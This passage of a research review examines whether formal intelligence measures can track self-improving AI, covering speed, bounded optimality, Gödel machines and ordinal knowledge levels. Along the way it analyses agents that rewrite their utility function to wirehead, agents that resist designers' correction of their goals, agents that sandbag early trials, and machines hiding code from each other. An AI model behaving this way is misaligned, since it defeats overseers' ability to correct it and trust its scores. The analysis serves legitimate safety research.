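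The other scale has some merit. Raising a success rate from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts failures to a tenth. If a task takes 50 steps and every step has to succeed, the first machine completes it about 0.5% of the time and the second about 60% of the time, so it would be strange to call the second machine "a tiny bit more intelligent." The formula can also undo an artificial ceiling. In the first section, s/(s + 100) put the scores of a steadily growing lineage under a limit of 1 without changing the machines. Applying 1/(1 − I) to those scores gives 1 + s/100, which again rises without limit. An upper limit on a score is therefore not enough to show that improvement must fade.

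But a proponent would still have to explain why these units suit every kind of task that Υ includes. The formula also needs adjusting for Υ. The perfect chess program scores exactly 1, but AIXI must score less because some computable environments give no reward whatever the agent does. If AIXI scored 0.8, 1/(1 − Υ) could never exceed 5. An unlimited scale would have to use the distance from AIXI's score, which nobody can compute.

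Hutter also replies to the upper limit without changing the scale. In a society of machines close to AIXI's level, a tiny advantage in Υ might decide which of them survives, gains power or transforms the universe. He compares this to winner-takes-all sports decided by a split second, though he calls the analogy weak. The scenario fits the rest of his account, since he expects machines to compete for computing resources.

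This reply supports the argument that AI is dangerous more than it supports the measure. If a difference of 0.0001 can decide the outcome, the size of a gain in Υ no longer indicates how much the gain matters. The agent with the higher score might not win, since Υ averages over all environments and a contest is only one of them. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, even though its Υ would be very low.

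### Why a faster program gains nothing

A machine can also improve without raising its score. Υ does not measure speed, because the environment waits for each action and the history does not record the delay. A machine that rewrites itself to compute the same actions a thousand times faster therefore gets the same score. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) point out in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that Υ would be the same even for an agent that needed infinitely more computation and so never acted in practice.

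Legg and Hutter left speed out deliberately. They consider resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that the definition need not mention such limits if they are an unavoidable part of reality, and that if a new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

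The rat example is a good argument against dividing a score by the resources used, but not against deadlines. Under a deadline, a rat that answered as well and as promptly as a person would get the same score. Adding limits to Υ is not superfluous either. Real machines already have limits, but these don't affect the score when the environment waits forever for an answer.

Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level. He quotes an argument for a speed explosion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In this argument, computing speed doubles every two years. Once machines of human ability do the research, the first doubling takes them two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals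 add up to less than four years, however many doublings there are. Hutter expects physical limits to stop the process before speed becomes infinite. Even without such limits, every machine in the series could run the same program and have the same Υ.

The effect of extra speed depends on what gets faster. If a simulated world and its inhabitants speed up together, the only change the inhabitants notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, provided its program uses that time. A chess program that thinks for one second per move will look further ahead on a faster computer and may choose better moves. It then has a different policy, which may have a higher Υ. A program that always looks six moves ahead will choose the same moves sooner, so its Υ will stay the same. Hutter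 concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. He predicts that a singularity would inevitably involve a speed explosion, but not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

Speed matters to the risk argument whether a measure assigns it to the agent or to the environment. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a possible upper bound on intelligence among the arguments against a singularity, but it also warns that a machine much faster than people would be very hard for them to control.

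### Scores with a clock

The obvious fix is to let the environment keep changing while the agent computes. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, treat an agent as a program together with a fixed machine that runs it one time step at a time, carrying out only a finite number of instructions in each step. If the program has not reached a decision by the end of a step, the agent may do nothing while the environment changes. In tournament chess, a program that searches to the end of the game would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

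Russell and Subramanian distinguish computable behaviour, which some program would eventually produce, from feasible behaviour, which some program can produce on the given machine at the right moment. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the machine can run has a higher expected score in the chosen environments.

Two of their sample decision procedures show how time limits affect the score. A careful one takes 7 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.7, and a rough one takes 5 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.5. Suppose a machine rewrites the careful procedure so that it gives the same answers in 3.5 seconds. Two environments, with weights of 0.5 and 0.25, each require a single decision. If neither has a time limit, the careful procedure scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.525 before and after the rewrite. Now suppose the first environment allows 10 seconds, the second allows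 5, and late answers earn nothing.

| Procedure | Time needed | Score without deadlines | Score with deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7 s | 0.525 | 0.35 |
| Careful, rewritten | 3.5 s | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Rough | 5 s | 0.375 | 0.375 |

With deadlines, the rewriting adds 0.175 to the score, and the rough procedure scores higher than the original careful one. But extra speed raises the score only when it lets a program meet a deadline it would otherwise miss. If the second environment allowed 8 seconds, the rewriting would add nothing. With the deadlines in the table, a further speedup from 3.5 seconds to a millisecond would add nothing either. The score also still has an upper limit, since no program can do better than give the best answer in time.

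Schaul and colleagues build time into Υ by giving the agent a fixed budget. They prefer environments that keep running while the agent thinks, so that a slow agent in effect passes its turn. They reject giving the agent unlimited time and penalizing it for the resources it uses, because "hyperactive" agents could exploit this. For example, an agent that acts at random, earning 0.01 per decision and making a thousand decisions a second, would earn 10 per second, while the careful procedure earns only 0.1.

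The test by Schaul and colleagues has a learning phase, in which rewards do not count, and an evaluation phase, in which the score is the average reward per completed episode. The agent decides when to switch and cannot switch back. They considered scoring the improvement between early and late trials, but an agent could then get a high score by playing badly on purpose at first. Measuring a self-improving machine's growth by comparing its earlier and later results has the same problem.

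They also suggest measuring time in units that do not depend on the hardware, such as the number of instructions executed. A faster chip would then not raise the score, but a rewrite that needs half as many instructions might. If time is measured in seconds, both can raise it. Hall's thousandfold speedup came from ten years of hardware progress, so it would count only if time were measured in seconds.

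### What a time limit costs

Υ applies to any agent and covers every computable environment that respects the cap on total reward. Both repairs give up some of this generality. Russell and Subramanian's framework scores a program on a particular machine. This suits a lineage that rewrites its code on fixed hardware, but the lineage cannot improve further once it reaches a bounded-optimal program. Hutter likewise finds an intelligence explosion implausible with fixed computing resources, even if the algorithms improve. If later generations get new hardware, a higher score could come from a better program or a better machine.

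Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard that depends less on the machine. A program meets it if, in all sufficiently complex environments, it does at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as any other program does on the original machine. They would be satisfied with such a program unless the factor were enormous. However, a program that is a thousand times too slow can meet this standard, so it gains generality by ignoring speed differences that the clock was meant to capture. Their proofs of bounded optimality cover only simple agents facing a series of separate decisions. Russell and Subramanian leave learning agents for later work, and remark that one with too small a program might have to keep rewriting itself.

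The measure that Schaul and colleagues propose applies only to computable agents, which excludes AIXI, and to tasks that end. To make it practical, they restrict the environments to games written in a game description language, and give more weight to games that run quickly and have short descriptions. The choice of language affects the scores. Tic-tac-toe takes two pages in a language developed at Stanford and six lines in Ludi, so its weight would differ greatly between the two. Schaul and colleagues accept this bias and suggest running several competitions with different languages.

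*An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) aims for a test that adapts to the subject's own time scale, so that it can evaluate both very slow and very fast systems. But if a test slows down for a slow machine, making that machine faster will raise its score only if the score also takes pace into account.

Someone could instead keep Υ's environments and weights but add a deadline for each action. A machine that cut its decision time from a minute to a second would score no higher if every deadline were an hour, but might score much higher if every deadline were ten seconds. Υ's definition doesn't determine which deadline to use, because its environments specify what follows each action but not how much time the machine has to choose it.

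## Count self-rewriting among the agent's actions

A deadline can make faster code score higher, but the framework still cannot represent a machine giving itself that code. The smallest change that would make this possible is to give the agent a second output while keeping it separate from the environment. At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action, which goes to the environment, and the policy it will follow at the next step.

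### An action that names the next policy

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) treat each action as a pair made up of a world action, such as pressing left, and the name of the policy the agent will follow next. The names can be computer programs, which an interpreter turns into the policies they compute. An agent that names its current policy at every step never modifies itself. Some policies have no name, because each policy is now a rule that outputs names, and there are more such rules than names.

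This distinguishes the rewriter, which replaces its code halfway through its life, from the learner, which never changes its code but has the same policy in the Legg–Hutter framework. The rewriter's history now shows a new name at the midpoint, while the learner's name stays the same throughout. Everitt and colleagues likewise count standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning as non-modifying, because a single policy covers everything such an algorithm does as it learns. If the names are programs, the history shows even a rewrite that only makes the code faster.

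Counting self-rewriting among the agent's actions gives the description that the change question requires when the machine rewrites itself. However, the rewriter and the learner still get the same score, 0.375. Everitt and colleagues work with utility, a score for histories of which reward is a special case, and prove that every self-modifying policy has an ordinary counterpart with the same expected utility. They construct the counterpart by keeping the world actions that the agent and its later versions would choose and leaving out the names of those versions.

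The proof needs an assumption that Everitt and colleagues call modification independence. It says that neither the utility of a history nor the probability of the next observation depends on which policies the agent has named. Rewriting can therefore affect the world only through the agent's later actions. This excludes environments that inspect the agent's code and those where rewriting has side effects, such as using up electricity that something else needed.

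### A bounded agent that chooses its own code

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, combine this kind of action with Legg's measure and with bounded optimality, the standard that picks out the best program a given machine can run. Their agent has a fixed number of computing steps per interaction and a fixed number of bits, which have to hold both its code and its working memory. If it exceeds either limit, default values replace its output. The value of following policy πₜ after history h is

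V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(a, πₜ₊₁ | o) Σ ρ(o′ | h, a) [γₜ u(h′) + V(πₜ₊₁, h′)].

The first sum runs over all pairs of an action a and a next policy πₜ₊₁, weighted by the probability that πₜ outputs that pair after the latest observation, o. The second runs over the next observation, o′, weighted by its probability under ρ, a mixture of environments like the one AIXI uses. The history h′ is h with a and o′ added. The bracket contains the utility of h′ times a weight γₜ, plus the value of continuing with the new policy. The weights for all steps sum to 1. The best agent is the initial policy with the highest value among those that stay within the limits. No program can determine which policy this is, but the policy itself is computable, unlike AIXI.

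Suppose an agent faces ten questions, each with a weight of 0.1, and has 100 computing steps for each. Its solver needs 120 steps per question, so it scores 0 if it keeps that solver. If it instead uses the first question's steps to write a solver that needs only 80, it misses that question but answers the other nine and scores 0.9. Without the time limit, the original solver would score 1, and rewriting it would lower the score to 0.9.

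The formula also helps compare the old and new code, because V(πₜ, h′) and V(πₜ₊₁, h′) score them from the same history. But if the old policy would rewrite itself a step later, its value includes the benefit of that rewrite. The difference then measures only the gain from rewriting now instead of a step later, unless someone removes the instruction to rewrite.

Orseau and Ring's version does not clearly separate rewriting from learning. A policy receives only the latest observation, so the agent must store anything it needs to remember in its next program. They suggest that the new program might be the old one with the last observation written into it. Learning is then a form of self-modification, and a learner's history shows changes just as a rewriter's does. Everitt and colleagues separate the two by giving every policy the full history, so the agent has a perfect memory without rewriting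 itself.

Every later version has the same limits on time and memory, so a lineage can find better code but not a better computer.

### The Gödel machine

Orseau and Ring define the best self-modifying agent but don't explain how a worse one could improve. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a procedure for such improvement, inspired by Kurt Gödel's work on formulas that refer to themselves.

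The machine's initial program has two parts. A problem solver deals with the environment and may be quite poor. A proof searcher looks for proofs about the whole machine, including the searcher itself. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the resources that computation uses, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which is typically the reward expected over the rest of the machine's life. The searcher goes through candidate programs until it proves that running one of them now has higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is. The machine then runs that program, which may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

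Leaving the software unchanged means continuing to search, so the comparison accounts for every rewrite that the searcher would find later. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem follows from this. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

A calculation shows how weak this guarantee can be. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and its current code earns 0.1 per step. The searcher has found program A, which would earn 0.5 per step and never change again, so switching to it is worth 500. A better program, B, would earn 0.9 per step.

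- If the searcher needs another 100 steps to find B and prove its worth, waiting is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 900 = 820. With true axioms, no proof in favour of A exists, and the machine waits.
- If it needs another 600 steps, waiting is worth 0.1 × 600 + 0.9 × 400 = 420. The machine switches to A if it can prove that this is better.
- If the searcher never proves anything, the machine earns 100.

The theorem holds in all three cases. It guarantees that the machine will not rewrite itself when waiting would be better, but it does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself or end up with the best program its hardware could run.

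The machine will always miss some real improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, and a machine with limited time will miss many provable ones too. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. This reply is unconvincing because engineers regularly adopt changes that have passed tests but have not been proved to be improvements. Consistent axioms can also be false, and if they misdescribe the environment, a valid proof could lead the machine to harm itself.

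Finding a proof may also take far too long. The initial searcher divides its time among programs that write proofs, and a program's share shrinks exponentially with its length. Schmidhuber proves that this method is as fast as any, up to a constant factor. But in a language with 16 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets about 16⁻²⁰ of the time. If it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search could take around 10²⁷ steps, or roughly 38 million years at a trillion steps a second. An early rewrite could speed up the search, but the initial searcher would have to find that rewrite first.

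A further problem for the self-improvement premise is that a gain in utility need not be a gain in intelligence. One of Schmidhuber's examples starts with AIXI(t,l), a computable version of AIXI with a very long set-up phase. In an environment where the agent gets the most reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, there may be a short proof that it should interrupt the set-up and start pressing. If the new program can only press the lever, the machine's expected utility rises but its Υ falls sharply.

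### Three ways to value the future

An agent that can rewrite itself needs to judge what its later versions will do. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to do this, and they let the agent replace its utility function as well as its policy.

A *hedonistic* agent judges each future outcome by the utility function it will have at that time. An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function and assumes that it will always follow its current policy. Everitt and colleagues expect agents to be ignorant in this sense if their designers adopted the dualistic framing. A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but takes into account that it will follow a new policy after rewriting itself.

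One of their examples of self-modification is a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. Suppose such a rover works for two days, and its utility function gives up to 1 per day for the data it collects. It can modify itself only on the first day, when it has three options. The safe route yields 0.5 and leaves the program intact, so the rover gets 1 the next day. The rocky route yields 0.6 but damages the computer, so the rover collects no data the next day. The rover can also stay where it is and replace its utility function with one that gives 1 whatever happens. It then collects no data on either day.

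| Choice on the first day | Realistic value | Ignorant value | Hedonistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 0.5 + 1 = **1.5** | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| Rocky route | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 + 1 = **1.6** | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 |
| New utility function | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = **2** |

The realistic rover takes the safe route. The ignorant one drives over the rocks because it expects to work normally the next day. The hedonistic one changes its utility function. Judged by the original utility function, they achieve 1.5, 0.6 and 0 respectively.

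Everitt and colleagues prove that, after any history, it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to switch to a utility function that always gives the maximum. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it do this by typing a command in place of a move. They also prove that an ignorant agent is indifferent between two plans that differ only in how the agent rewrites itself. If the rover could take the safe route either with or without scrambling its own program, the ignorant version would value both plans at 1.5 and might choose either.

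The theorem shows that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent actually reaches. Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well, but the theorem also shows that an optimal policy makes only harmless changes to itself, however it breaks ties. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals. The theorem implies that they will if they foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their current goals. The same tendency leads a realistic agent to resist its designers when they try to correct a badly chosen utility function.

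The theorem offers little support for the self-improvement premise. It concerns agents that are already optimal, which have nothing to gain by rewriting themselves.

### Small errors that grow

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but does not assume that the agent is perfectly rational. Its main case is an ε-optimizer, an agent whose choices have an expected discounted utility within ε of the best possible. Utility is at most 1 per step and the discount factor is γ, so no agent can get a discounted utility of more than 1/(1 − γ) from any point onward.

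They assume that the agent is an ε-optimizer at the start and ask how much worse its policy at step t can be than its original policy. The expected loss from that step onward is at most

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The bound grows because of discounting. A loss of 1 at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ when evaluated at step 1, so a choice that looks nearly perfect at the start can lead to a policy that is terrible much later. Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to a factor of γ by constructing a chain of policies, each of which selects the next. The early policies act well, but all of them act uselessly from a certain step on.

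They also consider agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong information. With γ = 0.95, an agent can earn at most 20. The table gives the largest possible losses when ε = 0.01.

| Imperfection | Step 1 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | 0.01 | 0.12 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Wrong utility function | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wrong beliefs about the environment | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

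The sizes of the rows are not directly comparable, because ε is an error in total expected utility in the first row, in the utility of a single step in the second, and in probabilities in the third. But only the first row grows. An agent that optimises perfectly with wrong information will not adopt a policy that looks worse to it, so being able to modify itself does not add to its losses. The same is true of an agent that discounts the future too heavily.

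These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would deteriorate this far. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, that nobody corrects it, and that modification independence holds. The results are a concern for designers who add a discount factor only to make the calculation manageable, but not for someone who really values the future at a discount, since the loss seen from step 1 never exceeds 0.01.

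A fixed policy, which cannot rewrite itself, could also look nearly optimal at step 1 if it acted well for 149 steps and uselessly afterwards. Self-modification makes a difference for a program that errs by at most ε at every step. That limit holds for as long as the program runs, but if the program can choose a replacement, the limit applies to that choice and not to everything the replacement does.

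Tětek and colleagues also prove that wherever the agent is an ε-optimizer, its later policy can outperform the original by at most ε. In the example, rewriting can therefore gain at most 0.01 but can lose 20. The possible gain is small because the agent starts near the optimum. The premise of recursive self-improvement concerns machines that start far below the optimum, and neither bound is very informative for them.

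### When rewriting undermines learning

A machine far from optimal has to decide from limited evidence whether a change is an improvement. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study this problem in supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples to label new ones. Their agent adopts a change if it can prove that the change raises its utility immediately, whereas a Gödel machine with the usual utility function would consider utility over the rest of its lifetime. The danger, which they call the utility–learning tension, is that a change can raise utility now but damage the conditions for learning later.

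The important quantity is capacity, which Wang and colleagues measure by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which a family of rules can produce every possible labelling. In their example, the agent classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever doing so improves its utility. The family of polynomials of degree at most d has capacity d + 1. With a degree of 49, the agent can fit any labelling of 50 distinct examples, even a random one, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will label new examples correctly.

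Their main theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible distribution of data. A self-modifying learner keeps such a guarantee if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach has finite capacity. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because a learner whose versions each contain a single rule, and so have zero capacity, has unlimited capacity overall if it could eventually reach any rule. Learning may still succeed without the guarantee, since the actual data may be much easier than the worst case.

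To preserve the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose two gates. The agent accepts a change only if the new version does better on separate test data by a set margin and stays within a family of rules whose capacity is capped in advance. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least τ, which limits how many changes the agent can accept. If its error rate starts at 0.30, the best rule under the cap has an error rate of 0.10, and τ is 0.02, it can accept at most ten changes. Under this scheme, further progress requires a higher cap, and a higher cap requires more data, which the agent cannot create by rewriting itself.

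The agent must not be able to weaken the gates either. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or guarding them with another gate, and they acknowledge that the last option leads to a regress they have not solved. The Gödel machine can replace its proof searcher, but only after proving that the replacement is worthwhile.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to safety training. A system also has to learn from human feedback and from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. If its capacity grows without limit, it may stop generalising from a finite number of corrections.

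*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) presents a model closer to current AI agents. Its agent consists of a fixed language model and the code around it, such as prompts, tools and sub-agents, which the agent can edit. The theory scores every version on the same distribution of user tasks, which directly answers the comparison question. It also treats editing as a separate kind of task, in which the agent receives material from its failures and has to propose a change. This resembles Chalmers's distinction between a capacity that people care about, H, and one that drives growth, G. Whether H and G rise together still has to be measured.

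### Changes from outside, and death

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the Gödel machine, and Orseau and Ring's formula above, the machine's own output determines its next program. Suppose again that an engineer installs better code at step 1,001. At step 1,000 the machine names its old policy as the next to act, but a different one acts instead. None of these models contains such a history, so they answer the change question for self-modification but not for outside changes.

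Orseau and Ring point out that neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can predict that people will update its code. They mention a partial remedy for the Gödel machine, in which outsiders submit new code with a proof that it is better, and the machine installs the code if the proof is valid. But engineers normally replace a program without having the old version check the new one first.

The framework can represent one kind of outside interference, destruction. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* treats death as missing probability, and this treatment also covers an engineer who may switch the machine off.

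The method always counts death as a reward of 0, so subtracting the same amount from every other reward can make an agent prefer death. Suppose an agent can earn 0.7 per step for ten more steps. Staying alive is worth 7, so it avoids death. If the designers subtract 1 from each of those rewards, staying alive is worth −3, and the agent prefers to die. In an environment without death, the same subtraction would not change which policy is best. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and seeks it if they are negative.

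AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, also becomes ever more confident that it will survive. Suppose an agent considers two environments equally likely, identical except that one carries a 10% risk of death at every step. After surviving ten steps, it gives the dangerous environment a probability of 26%, and after 50 steps about 0.5%. The agent never observes its own death, so its experience can only make the dangerous environment seem less likely. An outside observer of that one agent would reason in the same way, but could also watch other agents die. In the limit, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death falls to zero along the history it lives through, whatever the true risk. It may still expect to die if it takes actions it has so far avoided.

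## Score the successors an agent designs

In the dualistic framing, an agent cannot act on its own code, but it can build a successor, because the successor can be an ordinary object in the environment, like the lamp and the counter in the first section.

### A computer inside the environment

The workshop is an environment that contains a computer. For the first 1,000 steps, each of the agent's actions types one character of a program. The computer then runs the program as the player in the Two Coins Game, and the agent receives whatever the program wins. The program gets a million instructions per round, and if it hasn't answered by then, the computer makes a default guess. Without this limit, a program that ran forever would stop the environment from producing its next reward, and the environment would not be computable. Correct guesses earn the same shrinking rewards as before, so an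 agent that submits "always guess one" can expect the same total as if it had made those guesses itself.

We can also score the submitted program as an agent. Default actions fill any gaps, so the program assigns an action to every history. It therefore computes a policy and has a Υ. If the designer scores 0.30 and the program scores 0.35, the successor is more intelligent than its creator by this measure. For the rewriter, the same comparison required extracting the old code and removing the instruction to rewrite. Here both programs exist side by side, so we can compare them directly.

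In the workshop, an engineer who is part of the environment can also edit the successor's code, an intruder can corrupt it, and the successor can rewrite itself or write a third program if the computer allows it. The framework can therefore describe changes to every member of a lineage except the first. But calculating a successor's Υ treats it as an agent outside the environment again, so the score doesn't reflect how easily an intruder could overwrite its code.

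A successor's score also depends on the environment in which the agent wrote it and on the agent's history up to that point. An agent that has watched 10,000 coin games may submit better code than it would have submitted at the start. Chalmers's G′ is the score of the best system that an agent has the capacity to create, and "capacity" has to mean more than a nonzero chance. An agent that types at random from 50 symbols has a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁷⁰ of producing any particular 100-character program, so if any nonzero chance counted, it would have the capacity to write every such program. A more sensible definition would use the average Υ of the programs an agent submits in a stated environment after a stated history.

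The reward in the workshop is a poor measure of that average. "Always guess one" earns the highest possible expected reward when the coins are fair, but its Υ is very low. To reward the design of intelligent successors, an environment would have to test each program on many tasks that the designer could not foresee.

### How little design skill adds to the score

If describing the workshop takes 20 bits, its weight is 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, so an agent that masters it gains at most that much in Υ. It is therefore easy to construct two agents where the more intelligent by Υ is the worse designer.

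The *player* is slightly better at a simple game that takes 10 bits to describe, but it submits an empty program in the workshop. The *designer* is slightly worse at the game and submits excellent code, which earns the maximum in a version of the workshop where that is possible. The two agents earn the same in every other environment.

| Environment | Weight | Player earns | Designer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
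| Simple game (10 bits) | 0.000977 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Workshop (20 bits) | 0.00000095 | 0 | 1 |
| **Contribution to Υ** | | **0.000586** | **0.000489** |

The player has the higher Υ, although its successor does nothing and the designer's successor performs perfectly. The designer's skill in the workshop could put it ahead only if it scored within about 0.001 of the player in the simple game. In Chalmers's notation, G is higher for the player and G′ is higher for the designer, so a higher Υ does not imply a greater ability to make better successors.

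A defender of Υ can reply that one workshop is an unfair test, because design skill may raise an agent's score in many environments at once. An agent can write code in infinitely many environments, and their weights add up. Matching the weight of a single 10-bit environment takes 1,024 environments of 20 bits each, but one can also attach a computer to any environment and let the submitted code act in the agent's place. If attaching the computer adds c bits to the description, each new version has 2⁻ᶜ times the weight of the original. With c = 20, all these versions together have about a millionth of the weight of the originals, but with c = 5 they have about 3%. The reference machine is itself a computer, so a description might be able to reuse it, which could make c small. Nobody has calculated c, and its value would depend on the reference machine.

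Even a small c might not help much. Because Υ doesn't penalize thinking time, an agent that can act directly has little reason to build a helper, and in most of these environments it can earn the full reward while ignoring the computer. Design skill raises Υ only where the agent cannot do the work itself, for example when the task is behind a locked door. Engineers, by contrast, often build machines because the machines work faster than they do or can be copied many times, but Υ accounts for neither advantage.

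A more plausible version of the reply is that, among machines people are likely to build, those with a high Υ may well tend to be good designers. Designing a machine takes planning, prediction and pattern recognition, skills that also help in environments that contain no computer. This version needs evidence from actual machines, and it has to fail near the top of the scale, because AIXI cannot design anything with a higher Υ than its own.

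One could measure design skill by adding up weighted rewards only in environments like the workshop, then dividing by the total weight of those environments. If the workshop were the only one, the player would score 0 and the designer 1. This score would be a candidate for the self-amplifying capacity in Chalmers's two-capacity argument, with the successor's Υ as the capacity that people care about. Researchers would still need to measure both in each generation.

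### A ladder of infinite numbers

Υ gives no general answer to whether designers score higher than the agents they design. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), by the mathematician Samuel Alexander, introduces a measure that does give one for a very idealised kind of agent, and the answer counts against the self-improvement premise. Alexander scores what an agent knows, whereas Legg and Hutter score what it does. His agents neither act nor observe. He compares them to a system left in an empty room to list forever the theorems it knows. A program could produce the list, everything on it is true, and the agent knows whatever follows from what it knows.

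The scores are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and much later ω², and there is no largest ordinal. A sequence of ordinals that keeps decreasing must stop after finitely many steps, however large the first one is. For example, the first step down from ω must land on a finite number. If that number is a million, at most a million steps remain.

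Alexander represents ordinals by programs that print programs. A program that stops without printing anything is a code for 0. A program that prints only a code for 0 is a code for 1, and a program that prints only a code for 1 is a code for 2. In general, a program is an ordinal code if everything it prints is an ordinal code, and it stands for the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal whose code it prints. A short loop that prints codes for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever is therefore a code for ω, and a program that prints only that loop is a code for ω + 1. The computable ordinals are those that have a code.

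An agent knows that certain codes represent computable ordinals. Its intelligence level is the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals those codes represent. An agent that recognises only the codes for finite numbers, and recognises all of them, has level ω. If it also recognises the loop, which is a code for ω, its level is at least ω + 1.

Alexander justifies calling this intelligence by arguing that climbing the ladder takes creativity and an ability to generalise. Anyone can go from ω to ω + 1 and ω + 2 by repeating a trick, but reaching ω·2 requires seeing the pattern and writing a program that carries out all the repetitions. Reaching ω² requires doing the same for the jump from ω to ω·2. He conjectures that each such jump takes more intelligence than the last. He also accepts that an agent could be good at solving problems and poor at ordinals, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level"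 might be a better name.

This scale has an advantage over Υ for studying growth because it has no upper bound for agents to cluster beneath. Every agent still has a limit, since no program can print all the ordinal codes and nothing else. Such a program would be an ordinal code itself and would have to stand for an ordinal larger than its own. Ordinals also allow a lineage to improve forever without passing a fixed level, which is impossible on an ordinary numerical scale if each generation gains at least one point. Alexander imagines a master agent that designs better and better sub-agents forever while keeping all of them below itself. The sub-agents could have levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the master could have level ω. However, percentage gains don't make sense with ordinals, so the proportionality thesis would need a new formulation.

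### Why a parent outranks a child it can vouch for

Alexander says that agent A *totally endorses* agent B if A knows codes for everything B knows and knows that B is truthful. He proves that A then has a higher level than B, provided A knows that a program is an ordinal code if everything it prints is also an ordinal code.

The proof is short. A knows B's code, so it can write a program P that prints every ordinal code B would ever list. A also knows that B is truthful, so it knows that these really are ordinal codes. By the basic rule, A therefore knows that P is an ordinal code too. P stands for the smallest ordinal above all those on B's list, which is B's level. Since A knows a code for B's level, A's own level must be higher. If B has level ω, for example, A has a level of at least ω + 1.

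A only has to paste B's code into a larger program and reason about the result. It does not have to run B's code, so the theorem holds even if B is far too fast or complex for A to simulate.

Alexander applies the theorem to the intelligence explosion. A system that designs another presumably knows the new system's code. If it wants the new system to be intelligent, it should make sure that system doesn't believe mathematical falsehoods. The designer would then totally endorse its creation and outrank it. The theorem also implies that no infinite chain of agents exists in which each totally endorses the next, and this corollary holds even if a reader rejects ordinals as a measure of intelligence. Alexander concludes that an intelligence explosion, even if possible, is not a foregone conclusion.

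*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) compares this result with a principle in biology. The Knight–Darwin law, named after Andrew Knight and Charles Darwin, holds that any endless line of descent must include some organisms with more than one parent. In Alexander's version, truthful machines cannot go on forever creating successors alone if each parent knows its successor's code and truthfulness. He also applies the theorem to self-modification by treating the modified machine as the child of the original. Choosing at random among several designs does not avoid this limit, because a parent that knows the result will be truthful must know that every design is truthful, and so outranks them all.

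The child may still be faster than its parent and better at practical problems. Alexander thinks descendants might look like improvements for some time while their knowledge declines. As with Υ, a low score of this kind would not make a very fast machine easy to control.

Alexander proposes that machines could get around the theorem by collaborating. Two machines could each write half of a child's code and keep it secret from the other. Neither would know the full code, so the theorem would not imply that the child ranks below either of them. But if a single ancestor had created both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child would still rank below that ancestor. Alexander speculates that machines might therefore need variety to multiply, and that people who feared losing control could limit that variety, in the extreme case by building only one machine.

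Hiding half the code gives the parents no new ability and only prevents either of them from writing the program P. The theorem limits which children a parent can fully vouch for, but the parent might well create others.

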